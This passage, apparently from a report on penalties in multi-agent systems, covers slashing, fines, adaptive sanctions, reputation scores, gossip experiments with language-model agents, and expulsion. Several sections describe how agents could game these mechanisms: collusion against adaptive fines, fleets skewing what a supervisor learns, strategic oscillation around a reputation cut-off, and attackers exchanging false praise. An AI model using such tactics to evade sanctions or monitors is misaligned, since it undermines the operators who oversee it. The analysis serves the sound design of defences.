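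Validators sign every message cryptographically, so two conflicting messages signed by the same validator prove the violation to anybody who sees both. Another validator includes the proof in a block, and the protocol deducts the penalty automatically. The validator that reports the offence gets a small reward, and the protocol destroys the rest of the money. Nobody has to assess conflicting testimony or pursue the offender for payment. But few norms are this easy to monitor. No such proof would show, for example, that an agent in the compute pool had used more processor time than its quota.

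The penalty has two main parts. Under the rules that the Pectra upgrade introduced in May 2025, a validator immediately loses 1/4,096 of its stake, or about 0.008 ether out of 32. Before the upgrade it lost a full ether. About 18 days later the protocol makes a second deduction:

stake × min(1, 3*S* / *T*),

where *S* is the total stake of all validators slashed within a period of about 36 days around the offence, and *T* is the total stake in the system. For a validator that offends alone, this is close to zero. If validators holding 1% of all stake offend within the period, each loses 3% of its deposit, or 0.96 ether out of 32. At 10% each loses 9.6 ether, and at a third or more each loses everything.

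The formula bases the penalty on the danger. Contradictory votes threaten the agreement between validators only if about a third of the stake takes part, while a lone offender has usually made a mistake, such as running the same validator on two machines. A designer who cannot observe intentions can therefore treat the number of simultaneous offenders as evidence of an attack. This evidence is imperfect, because a fault in widely used software could make thousands of honest validators offend together and lose far more than one careless operator would. That risk gives operators a reason to choose less common software.

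The deposit still limits what slashing can deter. An attacker is in the same position as the pool agent with 25 credits if it stands to make more outside the system than its validators have staked, for example by betting on a fall in the price of ether.

### When a fine becomes a price

An operator that doesn't want to prevent every violation can set a price, like a usage fee, and let agents exceed their quotas if they pay for the harm. Suppose an agent gains 10 credits by exceeding its quota and costs the other agents 6. If the operator detects a quarter of violations, a charge of 24 credits makes the agent pay 6 on average, which covers the harm. The agent will still exceed its quota, and the pool as a whole is 4 credits better off. But if the harm is 14 credits, the same charge permits violations that cost the other agents more than the violator gains. In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984),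 the legal economist Robert Cooter recommends prices where officials can measure the harm accurately, and sanctions where they know more about what people should do than about how much harm each violation does.

People may treat a fine as a price even if nobody intends it as one. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested this in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a 20-week field experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child, then a little under three dollars, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. Over the following weeks, the number of late parents at the six centres roughly doubled. The centres abolished the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, but parents kept arriving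 late as often as they had under the fine.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. The first is that parents had felt socially obliged not to impose on the teachers, and the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. The second is that the parents' contracts did not specify what would happen if they were late, and parents learned from the small fine that the consequences were mild.

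The second explanation can apply to an agent without any social feelings. Suppose an agent in the pool does not know the penalty for exceeding its quota and assumes that the operator will expel violators, which would cost it 45 credits of future earnings. At a detection probability of 0.25, the expected cost is 11.25 credits, so it complies. If the operator then announces that the only penalty is a fine of 10 credits, the expected cost falls to 2.5 and the agent starts to exceed its quota. Dropping the fine will not restore compliance, because the agent has learnt that the operator does not expel violators.

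The experiment does not show that fines in general increase violations. It covered ten centres in one city, where parents and teachers knew each other, and the fine was tiny compared with the monthly fee of about 1,400 shekels. The fine was also flat, so a parent who was already 11 minutes late had no further financial reason to hurry. In Gneezy and Rustichini's *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), students without a performance bonus answered about 28 of 50 test questions correctly. Those who received a tenth of a shekel per correct answer got 23 right, and those who received a whole shekel got about 35. That study concerned rewards, but it suggests that a small incentive can backfire even when a large one works. For a calculating agent that already knows the penalties, adding a fine can only make a violation less attractive.

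### Raising and lowering fines by trial

The operator of the pool can set a fine of 40 credits because it knows that an agent gains 10 from a violation. Operators usually know neither the gain nor the agents' attitudes to risk. One solution is to adjust the fine according to how many agents break the norm.

Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira, in *Adaptive Deterrence Sanctions in a Normative Framework*, designed a framework that adjusts sanctions for agents that make contracts on behalf of businesses. Flaws in a contract can make it profitable for one party to break its commitments. The framework raises sanctions when violations are frequent and otherwise tries to lower them. It is meant to secure a certain level of compliance with as little interference as possible, so that agents continue to make contracts. In simulations, populations that were averse to risk or concerned about others ended up with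 lower sanctions than other populations.

A simplified version for the pool shows why. The operator raises the fine by 5 credits after any round in which it catches more than a tenth of the agents, and lowers it by 5 after any other round. The risk-averse agents described earlier, who start with 100 credits, comply once the fine exceeds 37.3. If all the agents are of this type, the fine rises to 40, falls to 35 when everybody complies, and rises again when they stop. With the risk-seeking agents, who need a fine of 48.5, it moves between 45 and 50. The operator doesn't need to know the agents' attitudes to risk, but it has to accept a burst of violations each time the fine drops too low.

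Such a mechanism responds only to the violations that the monitor records. If the detection probability *p* is 0.25, a recorded rate of 10% means that about 40% of agents are breaking the norm. If *p* fell to 0.1, the fine needed to deter risk-neutral agents would rise from 40 credits to 100. But even if every agent broke the norm, the monitor would catch only about a tenth of them, so the operator would often lower the fine. An operator that knows *p* can correct for this by dividing the recorded rate by *p*.

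Agents acting together could also exploit the adjustment. Starting from a fine of 40, they could all comply for eight rounds, until the fine fell to zero, and then all exceed their quotas for the eight rounds it would take to rise back to 40. Before discounting, each would earn an average of 45 credits more over the 16 rounds than by complying throughout. In a large population of independent agents this plan is unstable, because each member would rather break the norm as soon as the fine drops below 40 than wait for the others. A single owner with many agents would not have that problem. The operator could make the plan less profitable by lowering fines slowly and raising them quickly.

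### Learning which fines serve the system

Adjusting fines by the violation rate assumes that violations are bad for the system. *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019) does not make this assumption. Its method estimates whether compliance helps to achieve the operator's objectives, then sets a fine to increase or reduce compliance accordingly.

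They tested it on a simulated two-lane ring road. The norm is a speed limit with a fine of 0, 1, 2 or 3 units. The city council's objectives are short trips and few stationary cars. It can set a different fine for each of four contexts (light or heavy traffic, with or without an obstacle), so there are 4⁴, or 256, possible settings.

The supervisor, the program that sets the fines, has information about the preferences of four types of driver. Three types like to drive fast. One will pay up to 2 units to do so, another up to 1 unit, and the third nothing. The fourth type, cautious drivers, prefers to go slowly. If a quarter of the drivers belong to each type, 75% are willing to speed when the fine is 0, 50% when it is 1, 25% when it is 2, and none when it is 3. The share that actually speeds may be lower, because drivers stuck in traffic can't speed.

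A monitor in the running system records the context and whether drivers obey the norm. Every 50 time steps it also records whether the road met each objective. Trips count as short if they take less than 2.5 times as long as they would on an empty road. The second objective requires that fewer than 10% of cars are stationary.

The supervisor uses these records to train a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which arrows show which ones influence which, and tables give the probabilities. Here arrows lead from the context to the norm and to the objectives, and from the norm to the objectives. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, in *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks*, had first used such a network to choose between rules such as adaptive and static traffic lights. That earlier system regimented its norms, so there were no fines to set. In the ring road, the network gives the probability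 of meeting both objectives in a given context as

P(success) = P(success | obeyed) × P(obeyed) + P(success | violated) × P(violated).

If this probability is below a target, the supervisor revises the fine. Dell'Anna and colleagues propose two methods for doing this. The "synergy" method determines only whether violations should fall or rise. It moves to the nearest untried fine that should reduce violations if success is more likely when drivers obey, or increase them if success is more likely when drivers disobey. The "sensitivity" method also estimates how far the violation rate has to change. With a single norm, the slope of P(success) with respect to the violation rate is P(success | violated) − P(success | obeyed).

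Suppose the fine is 1 and half the drivers speed. The road meets its objectives 80% of the time when drivers obey and 40% when they don't, so P(success) is 0.6, below the target of 0.8. The slope of P(success) against the violation rate is −0.4, so the violation rate has to fall by 0.2/0.4, or 50 percentage points, to zero. The sensitivity method therefore raises the fine directly to 3. The synergy method raises it to 2 first, which increases P(success) only to about 0.7, so another revision is needed. After each change, the supervisor collects new data and repeats the process until it reaches the target or has no settings left to try.

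Dell'Anna and colleagues ran the experiment with two speed limits, 3 and 8 metres per second, and three populations: an even mix of the four types, one that was 75% cautious, and one in which 75% of drivers would pay up to 2 units to speed. They started each method from every possible setting. Across all six scenarios, the sensitivity method needed an average of 4.98 steps and the synergy method 14.73. Three search methods that ignored the data averaged 92.39 steps, but one very poor method accounts for most of that figure. The best of the three, which moved among the ten closest settings, averaged 31.48.

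Even that is a weak baseline. If *k* of the 256 settings meet the target, trying untried settings at random takes 257/(*k* + 1) − 1 revisions on average. The table lists this figure alongside the published results for the five scenarios with a stated *k*.

| Population and speed limit | Settings that meet the target | Random trial (calculated) | Best search without data | Synergy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
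| Even mix, 3 m/s | 73 | 2.5 | 8.7 | 15.8 | 1.7 |
| Even mix, 8 m/s | 17 | 13.3 | 49.4 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Mostly cautious, 3 m/s | 10 | 22.4 | 28.9 | 50.0 | 14.1 |
| Mostly cautious, 8 m/s | 49 | 4.1 | 59.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Mostly speeding, 8 m/s | 65 | 2.9 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 6.0 |

The sensitivity method beats random trial in four of the five scenarios, though by much less than the published averages suggest. The synergy method does well where more obedience reliably helps, but badly where a particular share of drivers must disobey. With mostly cautious drivers, the lower limit, light traffic and an obstacle, meeting the target required between 9% and 17% of drivers to break the norm, so raising fines until everybody complied would have made the traffic worse.

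In 2020 the team extended the method to several norms and tested it with a speed limit and a minimum distance between cars. Changing one fine can affect compliance with the other norm, since a driver who has to keep a longer distance may also have to slow down. Calculating each change as if the other norm stayed the same, then making both changes together, gave the worst results on average. It worked much better to calculate the changes jointly. In the hardest of twelve experiments, where only three of 256 settings met the target, the joint method needed about 12 revisions on average, compared with about 63 when settings were tried at random.

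### Imperfect monitors and strategic drivers

Dell'Anna and colleagues assume that the monitor detects every violation and that the supervisor is right about the drivers' preferences. Imperfect monitoring would distort both the fine and the data. If the monitor on the ring road caught only a quarter of the violations in the worked example, it would record a violation rate of 12.5% instead of 50% and count the other speeding drivers as obedient. The estimated chance of success when drivers obey would then fall from 80% to 63%, and the supervisor would wrongly conclude that even full compliance could not reach the 80% target.

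The supervisor can also draw the wrong conclusion from accurate records. Drivers can speed only when the road ahead is clear, so violations tend to occur when traffic is already flowing well. The network includes traffic density and obstacles, but any other cause of congestion could make speeding look beneficial, and the supervisor would then lower the fine.

The simulated drivers had fixed preferences and never tried to influence the fines, but real participants might. A driver asked how much it would pay to speed could understate the amount, so that the supervisor expected a small fine to deter it. This would probably work only for a while, because the violations would continue and the supervisor would try other fines. A large fleet could do more damage by manipulating what the network learns. If its cars caused jams whenever they obeyed the limit and drove smoothly whenever they broke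 it, the supervisor would learn that obedience was harmful. The operator could guard against this by varying the fine at random and comparing the results, rather than relying on whatever drivers happened to do.

The ring road also had a loophole. After fining a car, the monitor did not fine it again for speeding until it had completed a full lap, so a driver who had been fined once could speed for the rest of the lap without paying more.

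### Revising the norm instead of the fine

If traffic flows best when some drivers break a limit of 3 metres per second, the limit itself may be wrong. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) shows how to revise the norm itself without information about the agents' preferences. The norms it considers are prohibitions with a condition and a deadline, such as a limit of 70 km/h that applies to a vehicle from the second kilometre of a motorway until it reaches the seventh.

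The method starts from records of complete journeys. An evaluator outside the system labels each journey good or bad, in this case by its carbon dioxide emissions and duration. A perfect norm would prohibit all the bad journeys and permit all the good ones. Deciding whether such a norm exists is NP-complete, meaning no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. The method therefore generates a limited number of candidates by tightening, loosening or otherwise changing the existing norm, and chooses the one that most accurately separates the good recorded journeys from the bad.

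In 100 simulations with 1,500 vehicles each, the original norms, which the researchers had picked at random, classified 54% of journeys correctly on average. Loosening the norms raised this only to 56%, because most were already too permissive. Tightening them raised it to 75%, and allowing any kind of change raised it to 78%.

These percentages measure how well the new norms fit journeys that drivers made under the old ones. Drivers may change their behaviour once a new norm is in force, and the size of the change depends on the fine. An operator that stops estimating preferences when it writes the norm must still find a sufficient penalty, either by estimating what agents would pay or by trial. The labels also need protection because the program treats them as correct. An owner who could influence the evaluator, or make its vehicles' emissions look lower than they were, could get its own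 way of driving permitted without paying a fine.

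## Reputation damage as a penalty

Reputation damage penalizes an agent by leading other agents to withhold business, so unlike a fine, it doesn't have to be collected. An agent cannot avoid the loss by emptying its account, and even an agent with no money has future earnings to lose. But the penalty works only if other agents cooperate in imposing it, which is why Josang, Ismail and Boyd call reputation systems "collaborative sanctioning systems" in *A Survey of Trust and Reputation Systems for Online Service Provision*.

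### From a bad report to a loss

For reputation damage to work as a penalty, somebody must observe the violation and report it. A central system or each individual agent then combines the report with earlier ones, and future partners must treat the violator differently as a result. Joseph's warning to others about Mary in the electricity market did not harm her until somebody declined to pool solar power with her.

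The penalty can fail at any of these steps. If *p* is the chance that somebody notices and reports a violation, *a* is the share of partners who act on the report, and *L* is what the violator would lose if all of them did, the threat deters a calculating agent when

*p* × *a* × *L* ≥ *g*.

If observers notice three-quarters of violations and report three-quarters of those, and three-quarters of partners act on what they learn, the expected loss is only 42% of *L*. Reporting is often the weakest step. Jøsang and Ismail (2002) point out in *The Beta Reputation System* that people may not bother to give feedback, and that negative feedback is hard to elicit.

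### How reports become a score

Jøsang and Ismail's system counts reports. An agent with *r* good reports and *s* bad ones has the score

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

An agent's score is the estimated probability that its next dealing will go well, assuming that all probabilities were equally likely before the first report. An agent with no reports scores 0.5, and one with seven good reports and one bad one scores 0.8. The counts of good and bad reports don't have to be whole numbers, so a partner can split its report between good and bad, and the system can give more weight to reports about valuable deals.

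In this simple form, a long record protects a violator. One bad report lowers the score from 0.990 to 0.980 after 98 good reports, but from 0.900 to 0.818 after only eight. According to *Information-Sharing over Adaptive Networks with Self-interested Agents* (2014), agents can cheat over time under cumulative and average scores because of this weight given to past conduct. Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the system multiplies both counts before it adds a new report. With a factor of 0.9, the two counts together never exceed 10, and a bad report lowers the score of a long-standing member with a clean record from 0.917 to 0.833.

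A moving-average score has a similar effect and stores only one number:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest outcome.

Suppose an agent's new reputation score is 0.9 times its old score plus 0.1 times the latest outcome, which is 1 for a round of compliance and 0 for a recorded violation. One violation lowers a perfect score from 1 to 0.9, and after *k* further rounds of compliance the score is still 0.1 × 0.9ᵏ below 1. *MiniRep* (2026), a study of debates among several agents, includes a score of this kind with weights of 0.85 and 0.15.

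EigenTrust weights each report by the standing of the agent that makes it. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed it for file-sharing networks, where some members supplied fake files. Each agent divides a total trust of 1 among the others, in proportion to its surplus of good over bad experiences with them. With a surplus of three from one agent and one from another, it gives them 0.75 and 0.25. The global trust of agent *j* is then

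*t*ⱼ = Σᵢ *t*ᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ,

where *c*ᵢⱼ is the share of its trust that agent *i* gives to *j*. Since every *t* depends on the others, the algorithm starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the values settle, which took fewer than ten repetitions in a simulated network of 1,000 agents.

EigenTrust gives each agent a total of 1 unit of trust to distribute, so colluding agents cannot award one another enormous scores. They could still pass trust around among themselves, so the algorithm assigns a fixed fraction of all trust to a few agents known to be reliable, such as those run by the network's designers. In simulations where malicious agents acted independently and made up as much as 70% of the network, only about a tenth of downloads were fake, mostly because of honest agents' mistakes. EigenTrust is limited as a penalty, however, because it counts any surplus of bad experiences as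 zero. An agent that has cheated a partner therefore receives no less trust from that partner than a stranger does.

### What one violation costs in the compute pool

Suppose the 5 credits an honest agent earns each round come from partners who can see its moving-average score, and the 10 extra credits from exceeding the quota come from running more of its owner's jobs. An agent with a score of 1 exceeds its quota once, the monitor records the violation, and the agent complies from then on.

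If partners pay in proportion to the score, the agent earns 4.5 credits in the next round, then 4.55, then 4.595. The shortfall starts at 0.5 and shrinks by a tenth each round. The agent also discounts each round by a tenth, so the present value of its loss is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9² × 0.45 + 0.9³ × 0.405 + … = 0.45 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.4 credits.

The violation gained 10 credits, so this loss does not deter it even if detection is certain. Greater patience would not change the result, because even without discounting the shortfalls total only 5 credits, or one round's pay. Changing the weights in the formula does not help either, because a score that falls further after a violation also recovers sooner, and the undiscounted total is still 5.

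Partners could instead pay nothing until the score is back to 0.95. The score is still 0.053 short of 1 after six rounds of compliance and 0.048 short after seven, so the agent loses seven rounds' earnings:

5 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁷) = 45 × (1 − 0.9⁷) ≈ 23.5 credits.

The same report and the same score now cost the violator nearly ten times as much, only because partners respond differently. The threat deters the agent if *p* × 23.5 is at least 10, which requires a detection probability of about 0.43. But the pool's detection probability is only 0.25, so deterrence would require a loss of 40 credits. To impose that loss, partners would have to insist on a score of about 0.989 and withhold pay for 21 rounds.

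Agents can exploit a cut-off that is too low. If partners accept any score of 0.85 or more, an agent can exceed its quota in one round out of every eleven indefinitely without losing pay, even under perfect monitoring. Designers call this strategic oscillation. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) lists it, along with fake transactions and dishonest feedback, as a known weakness of decentralised reputation systems.

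An agent already below the cut-off also has less to lose. Suppose the violator exceeds its quota again in its first unpaid round and the monitor catches it. It will lose another seven rounds' pay, but only after the six unpaid rounds it already faced. The present value of that loss is 23.5 × 0.9⁶, or about 12.5 credits, so deterring the second violation requires a detection probability of 0.80.

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, found that an eBay seller's first negative rating turned weekly sales growth of 5% into a decline of 8%. Later negative ratings did much less damage, and they arrived 25% faster than the first. Sellers may have become careless once they had less to lose, but buyers may also have been more willing to complain about a seller who already had a negative rating.

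### When the threat deters

A reputational penalty takes effect over time, so unlike an immediate fine, its deterrent effect depends on the agent's patience. With δ = 0.99, losing seven rounds' pay costs the agent 33.6 credits, and a detection probability of 0.30 is enough to deter it. With δ = 0.5, the loss is worth just under 5 credits, and the agent breaks the norm even if it is sure to be caught.

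The threat of reputation damage also depends on the agent expecting to keep dealing with the others. If it plans to leave after two more rounds, it can lose at most 8.6 credits. Cabral and Hortacsu found that eBay sellers received more negative feedback just before they left than over their whole careers. This is consistent with sellers no longer caring about their ratings, although bad ratings may also have driven them out. Even an agent that plans to stay can lose only its future earnings, worth 45 credits in the pool, so the threat cannot deter a violation that would earn it more than that. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they built up by rating each other and making honest sales.

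Information about the violation has to reach other partners. If the agent has ten equally valuable partners and only one knows what it did, a seven-round boycott costs it 2.3 credits rather than 23.5. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, analysed this condition with a donation game, in which a donor can pay a cost *c* to give another agent a larger benefit *b*. Agents alternate between giving and receiving, and no two meet twice, so a recipient can never repay its donor. Suppose everybody gives only to agents that have never refused. A donor that gives now and in future expects

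−*c* + γ*b* − γ²*c* + γ³*b* − … = (γ*b* − *c*) / (1 − γ²),

where γ is the discount factor. A donor that refuses gets nothing from then on. Giving is therefore worthwhile if γ ≥ *c*/*b*. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, even an agent with a discount factor of 0.2 would give.

This result holds only if everyone knows who refused, for instance because recipients report it truthfully. If only the two agents involved know, refusing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which no agent would gain by changing its plan. Refusing is also the only equilibrium if everyone knows which round will be the last, because nobody has a reason to give in that round, or therefore in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Reports can also be noisy or reach only a few agents. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites work by Hilbe and colleagues in which well-known rules for judging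 others became unstable once agents observed conduct privately and their opinions diverged.

Finally, partners have to act on what they learn. Even when all reports in the donation game are public and true, everyone refusing to donate is still an equilibrium, because a bad report does an agent no harm if everybody ignores it. In the compute pool, a partner might go on buying from an agent that exceeds its quota, because the slowdown affects others.

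Acting on a score is also useless if the score measures the wrong thing. In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate three comments by each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for software agents. The ratings were almost uncorrelated with karma, the platform's score. Median karma was 117 among agents with low ratings and 116 among those with high ratings.

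### False and retaliatory reports

An operator has to decide to impose a fine, but anyone who can submit a report can damage a reputation. If false reports hit a compliant agent in 5% of rounds, its record for the previous seven rounds is clean only 70% of the time. With the cut-off at 0.95, the agent therefore goes unpaid in at least three rounds out of ten. Raising the cut-off to 0.989 increases that to about two-thirds of rounds or more.

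Fear of retaliation also suppresses true reports. An agent that gains nothing by reporting a violation, and could lose 23.5 credits if the violator reports it in return, will keep quiet. *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce* describes research by Resnick and others which found that eBay ratings were almost always positive, and that buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were highly correlated. This suggests that users reciprocated both good and bad ratings. In May 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative feedback for buyers. Airbnb instead hides each side's review from the other until both have had a chance to write one.

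Some systems discard reports that look dishonest. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) describes a filter for Beta scores that removes any rater whose ratings are too far from the overall result, recalculates the score, and repeats this until there are no more raters to exclude. If most raters are dishonest, however, the filter removes the honest ones.

Cairn, the reputation service that Chard and colleagues built for language-model agents, limits the effect of each report instead. It pulls scores based on little evidence towards 0.5, so a single worst-possible report lowers a newcomer's score only from 0.5 to 0.458, where the plain Beta formula would give 0.333. This protects newcomers from slander, but it also makes a single true report a very mild penalty. In simulations, agents that gave every other agent the worst rating did little harm until their numbers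 approached half, when the system wrongly flagged almost all the honest agents.

A system can also penalise the agent that makes a report. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, in which an agent loses reputation if it disputes an entry and reviewers reject the dispute. Johnson acknowledges that this penalty can discourage legitimate challenges, and offers a bonus for successful ones to offset this. The simulations of the protocol did not test the penalty or the bonus.

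### Newcomers and established agents

A newcomer has no record, so the system has to choose its first score. If the pool starts newcomers at 0.5 and partners require 0.95, an honest newcomer works for 22 rounds without pay, three times as long as an established agent that the monitor has just caught. Membership is then worth 4.9 credits to the newcomer instead of 50. A higher starting score would avoid this, but it would also let a violator escape a bad score by returning under a new identity. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* describes Sporas, an early reputation system that starts newcomers at the minimum score to prevent this. Sporas also adjusts high scores less than low ones, which further favours established members.

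An agent's lead in trust can grow by itself. In a simulation by Kamvar and colleagues with 20 honest agents, everybody downloaded from the most trusted agent that had the file. That agent gained more trust with each download and was on course to supply almost everything it could. A different agent came out on top in each run, so success owed much to luck. When agents instead chose sources at random in proportion to trust, the busiest one supplied only 8% of files. They also reserved a 10% chance of selection for agents with zero trust, since newcomers could otherwise never earn any.

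When agents refuse to deal with low scorers, they also stop gathering new evidence about them. Chard and colleagues measured how well Cairn identified liars on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Cairn scored 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they merely favoured high scorers. Its score fell to 0.07 when agents dealt only with those above a fixed score and confidence level, because nobody gathered the reports that would have exposed the liars.

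In the compute pool, the operator's monitor keeps recording outcomes while partners withhold pay. If the score depended on partners' own reports, their refusal would freeze it below 0.95, making a seven-round penalty permanent. Cairn avoids this by letting old reports fade with a half-life of three days, so a shunned agent's score drifts back towards neutral and the agent gets another chance. A dishonest agent can exploit this by waiting. In Johnson's protocol, inactivity reduces the good and bad counts in the same proportion, so waiting makes the score less certain but does not improve it.

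### Experiments with gossip

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu et al., 2025) tests whether language-model agents cooperate more when they can judge one another. In its system, RepuNet, each agent rates the others with a written description and a number from −1 to 1. After an encounter, the agent revises its opinion of its partner and of its own standing, and decides whether to keep the partner as a contact. It may also gossip to a third agent, which then revises its own opinion. The language model makes all these judgements without a formula.

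Twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini took part, some told to favour the common good and others to favour themselves. They played a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They also decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme, and played an investment game in which the recipient could break a promise to share the proceeds. Ren and colleagues ran each game five times and repeated the tests with parts of RepuNet switched off. The table shows average cooperation over the last five rounds.

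| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added only two to four percentage points to what agents achieved by judging their own partners. That is plausible in a group of 20, where agents soon meet one another, but it is weak evidence about large systems in which most partners are strangers. About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving game was positive, whereas people are more willing to pass on bad news. When most gossip is positive, a violator mostly risks not being praised, and other agents would have to treat the lack of praise as a warning.

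The experiment also does not show why the agents cooperated. They may have expected to lose contacts if they defected, but RepuNet repeatedly prompted them to consider how others saw them, which could have encouraged cooperation by itself.

Zhu and colleagues gave all their agents the goal of maximising their own long-term reward. Their system, ALIGN, lets the recipient in each encounter gossip about the donor by sending a public message in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. They tested eight language models in the donation game with a discount factor of 0.99 and no fixed end. Without gossip, six of the models never gave anything, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave in 8% of cases and GPT-4o mini in 36%. With gossip, the rates ranged from 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1. Each agent decided whether to give only four times per run.

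The models built for step-by-step reasoning behaved much like calculating agents. They mostly refused to give when the game had a known end, even with gossip, and gave more as the discount factor rose. Some of the chat models gave even when the game gave them no incentive to. After a refusal, the reasoning models usually sent criticism, while the chat models mainly sent neutral comments. The damage a violation does to a reputation may therefore depend on which models see it.

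Zhu and colleagues also added two attackers that never gave anything, but praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the attackers because they checked the gossip against their own experience. Replacing the messages with a 1 or 0 sharply reduced cooperation unless the agents were told which number meant approval. Even then, several models did worse.

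*Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) studied agents that learn by trial and error instead of using a language model. Each agent keeps a moving-average opinion of the others and averages it with the opinions of agents within a set distance. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with 15 agents, those without reputations learned to defect, while those with reputations cooperated in about 95% of rounds, regardless of that distance.

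This was partly because Wu and Silva added each agent's reputation, a number from −1 to 1, directly to its reward. Defecting gained an agent 1 point a round, while the difference between the worst and best reputations was worth 2. The operator of an open system cannot add reputation to an agent's reward, so the agent's loss would have to come from partners refusing to deal with it.

How far opinions spread mattered more in Wu and Silva's second game, where ten agents gathered apples that stopped regrowing wherever the agents picked them all. Agents could also briefly remove one another from play. Average returns were about 50 without reputations and above 110 with them. Returns were highest when agents shared every opinion with everybody, but they were also less equal, possibly because the whole population targeted agents with bad reputations, who could not recover. Sharing opinions only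 with neighbours kept most of the benefit without making returns less equal. All the agents shared their opinions truthfully, so the experiment did not test how far a false accusation would spread.

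## Loss of roles, suspension and expulsion

Partners who stop dealing with a violator take away part of its future earnings. An operator can do the same directly by withdrawing a permission, or by suspending or permanently closing the violator's account. Like reputation damage, these penalties work on violators with no money, but they can also prevent further violations by an agent that ignores them.

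### Forms of exclusion

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) divides the sanctions a platform could impose on colluding agents into three classes. Reward or score penalties include negative training rewards and lower reputation scores. Capability sanctions remove an ability, such as calling a certain tool, reading shared memory or sending messages. Participation sanctions restrict an agent's access to other agents. The mildest of these, "soft exclusion", leaves the agent in the system but confines it to a few partners or a low-stakes market, under closer scrutiny. The heavier ones are suspension for a set period and permanent expulsion.

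Authorities use similar measures against people and firms. The World Bank barred the construction company Colas Madagascar for two years for collusive and fraudulent practices. After two waste firms agreed to raise their prices, an Australian court banned their former heads for five years from managing companies. The executives could still do other work.

Software platforms can make an agent's roles depend on its reputation. In Johnson's protocol for a shared knowledge base, an agent needs a minimum reputation score to contribute entries, a higher one to review them and a still higher one to dispute them. The protocol also limits how often an agent may act. Members can also exclude a violator themselves, by refusing to deal with it or voting it out.

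### Containing an agent that ignores penalties

Suppose an agent in the compute pool exceeds its quota in every round, whatever the penalty, because its owner never reads the accounts. If the operator only fines it, it breaks the norm 100 times in 100 rounds. If the operator expels it the first time the monitor catches it, it commits only four violations on average, since the detection probability is 0.25. If the operator instead suspends it for 21 rounds each time, it violates the norm for about four rounds between suspensions, or in about 16% of all rounds.

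Containment matters most for agents that cannot learn from a penalty. Johnson points out that many agents keep no memory between interactions, so an agent may not remember a sanction from the previous round. The protocol therefore relies on restrictions that the platform enforces whether or not the agent is aware of them. For agents that seem faulty rather than hostile, Johnson proposes a quarantine. The platform gives their votes less weight and puts their contributions in a low-priority queue, but does not count their errors towards heavier penalties. If the owner does not repair the agent in time, the normal penalties apply. Johnson did not simulate these sanctions, so the proposal offers no evidence of how well they work.

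A restriction can also contain an agent without deterring it, as the permanent hard cap described earlier did. A restriction deters only if it takes away something the agent would have earned by complying.

### What membership is worth

Expulsion costs an agent in the pool 45 credits of future earnings, or an expected 11.25 at a detection probability of 0.25, which is just enough to deter a violation that gains 10. A suspension of *n* rounds costs the agent as much as a boycott by all its partners for the same time:

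45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) credits.

As with the boycott, a suspension must last 21 rounds to reach the required 40 credits. The agent discounts later rounds so heavily that expulsion costs it only about 5 credits more than a 21-round suspension.

The table applies the same calculation to milder measures, with invented figures for what each takes away. All of them start in the next round, and all except the suspensions are permanent.

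| Measure | Present cost to the agent | Largest gain deterred at *p* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction to low-stakes jobs that pay 3 credits a round instead of 5 | 18 | 4.5 |
| Rate limit that halves honest earnings | 22.5 | 5.6 |
| Loss of an auditor's role that pays 3 extra credits a round | 27 | 6.75 |
| Refusal to deal by six of ten equally valuable partners | 27 | 6.75 |
| Suspension for 10 rounds | 29.3 | 7.3 |
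| Suspension for 21 rounds | 40.1 | 10.0 |
| Expulsion | 45 | 11.25 |

The threat of losing a role deters misconduct only if the role is worth having. An unpaid auditor would lose nothing by being removed, and might be glad to stop doing the work.

More generally, if an honest member earns *w* credits a round and could earn *u* elsewhere, expulsion deters when

*p* (*w* − *u*) δ / (1 − δ) ≥ *g*.

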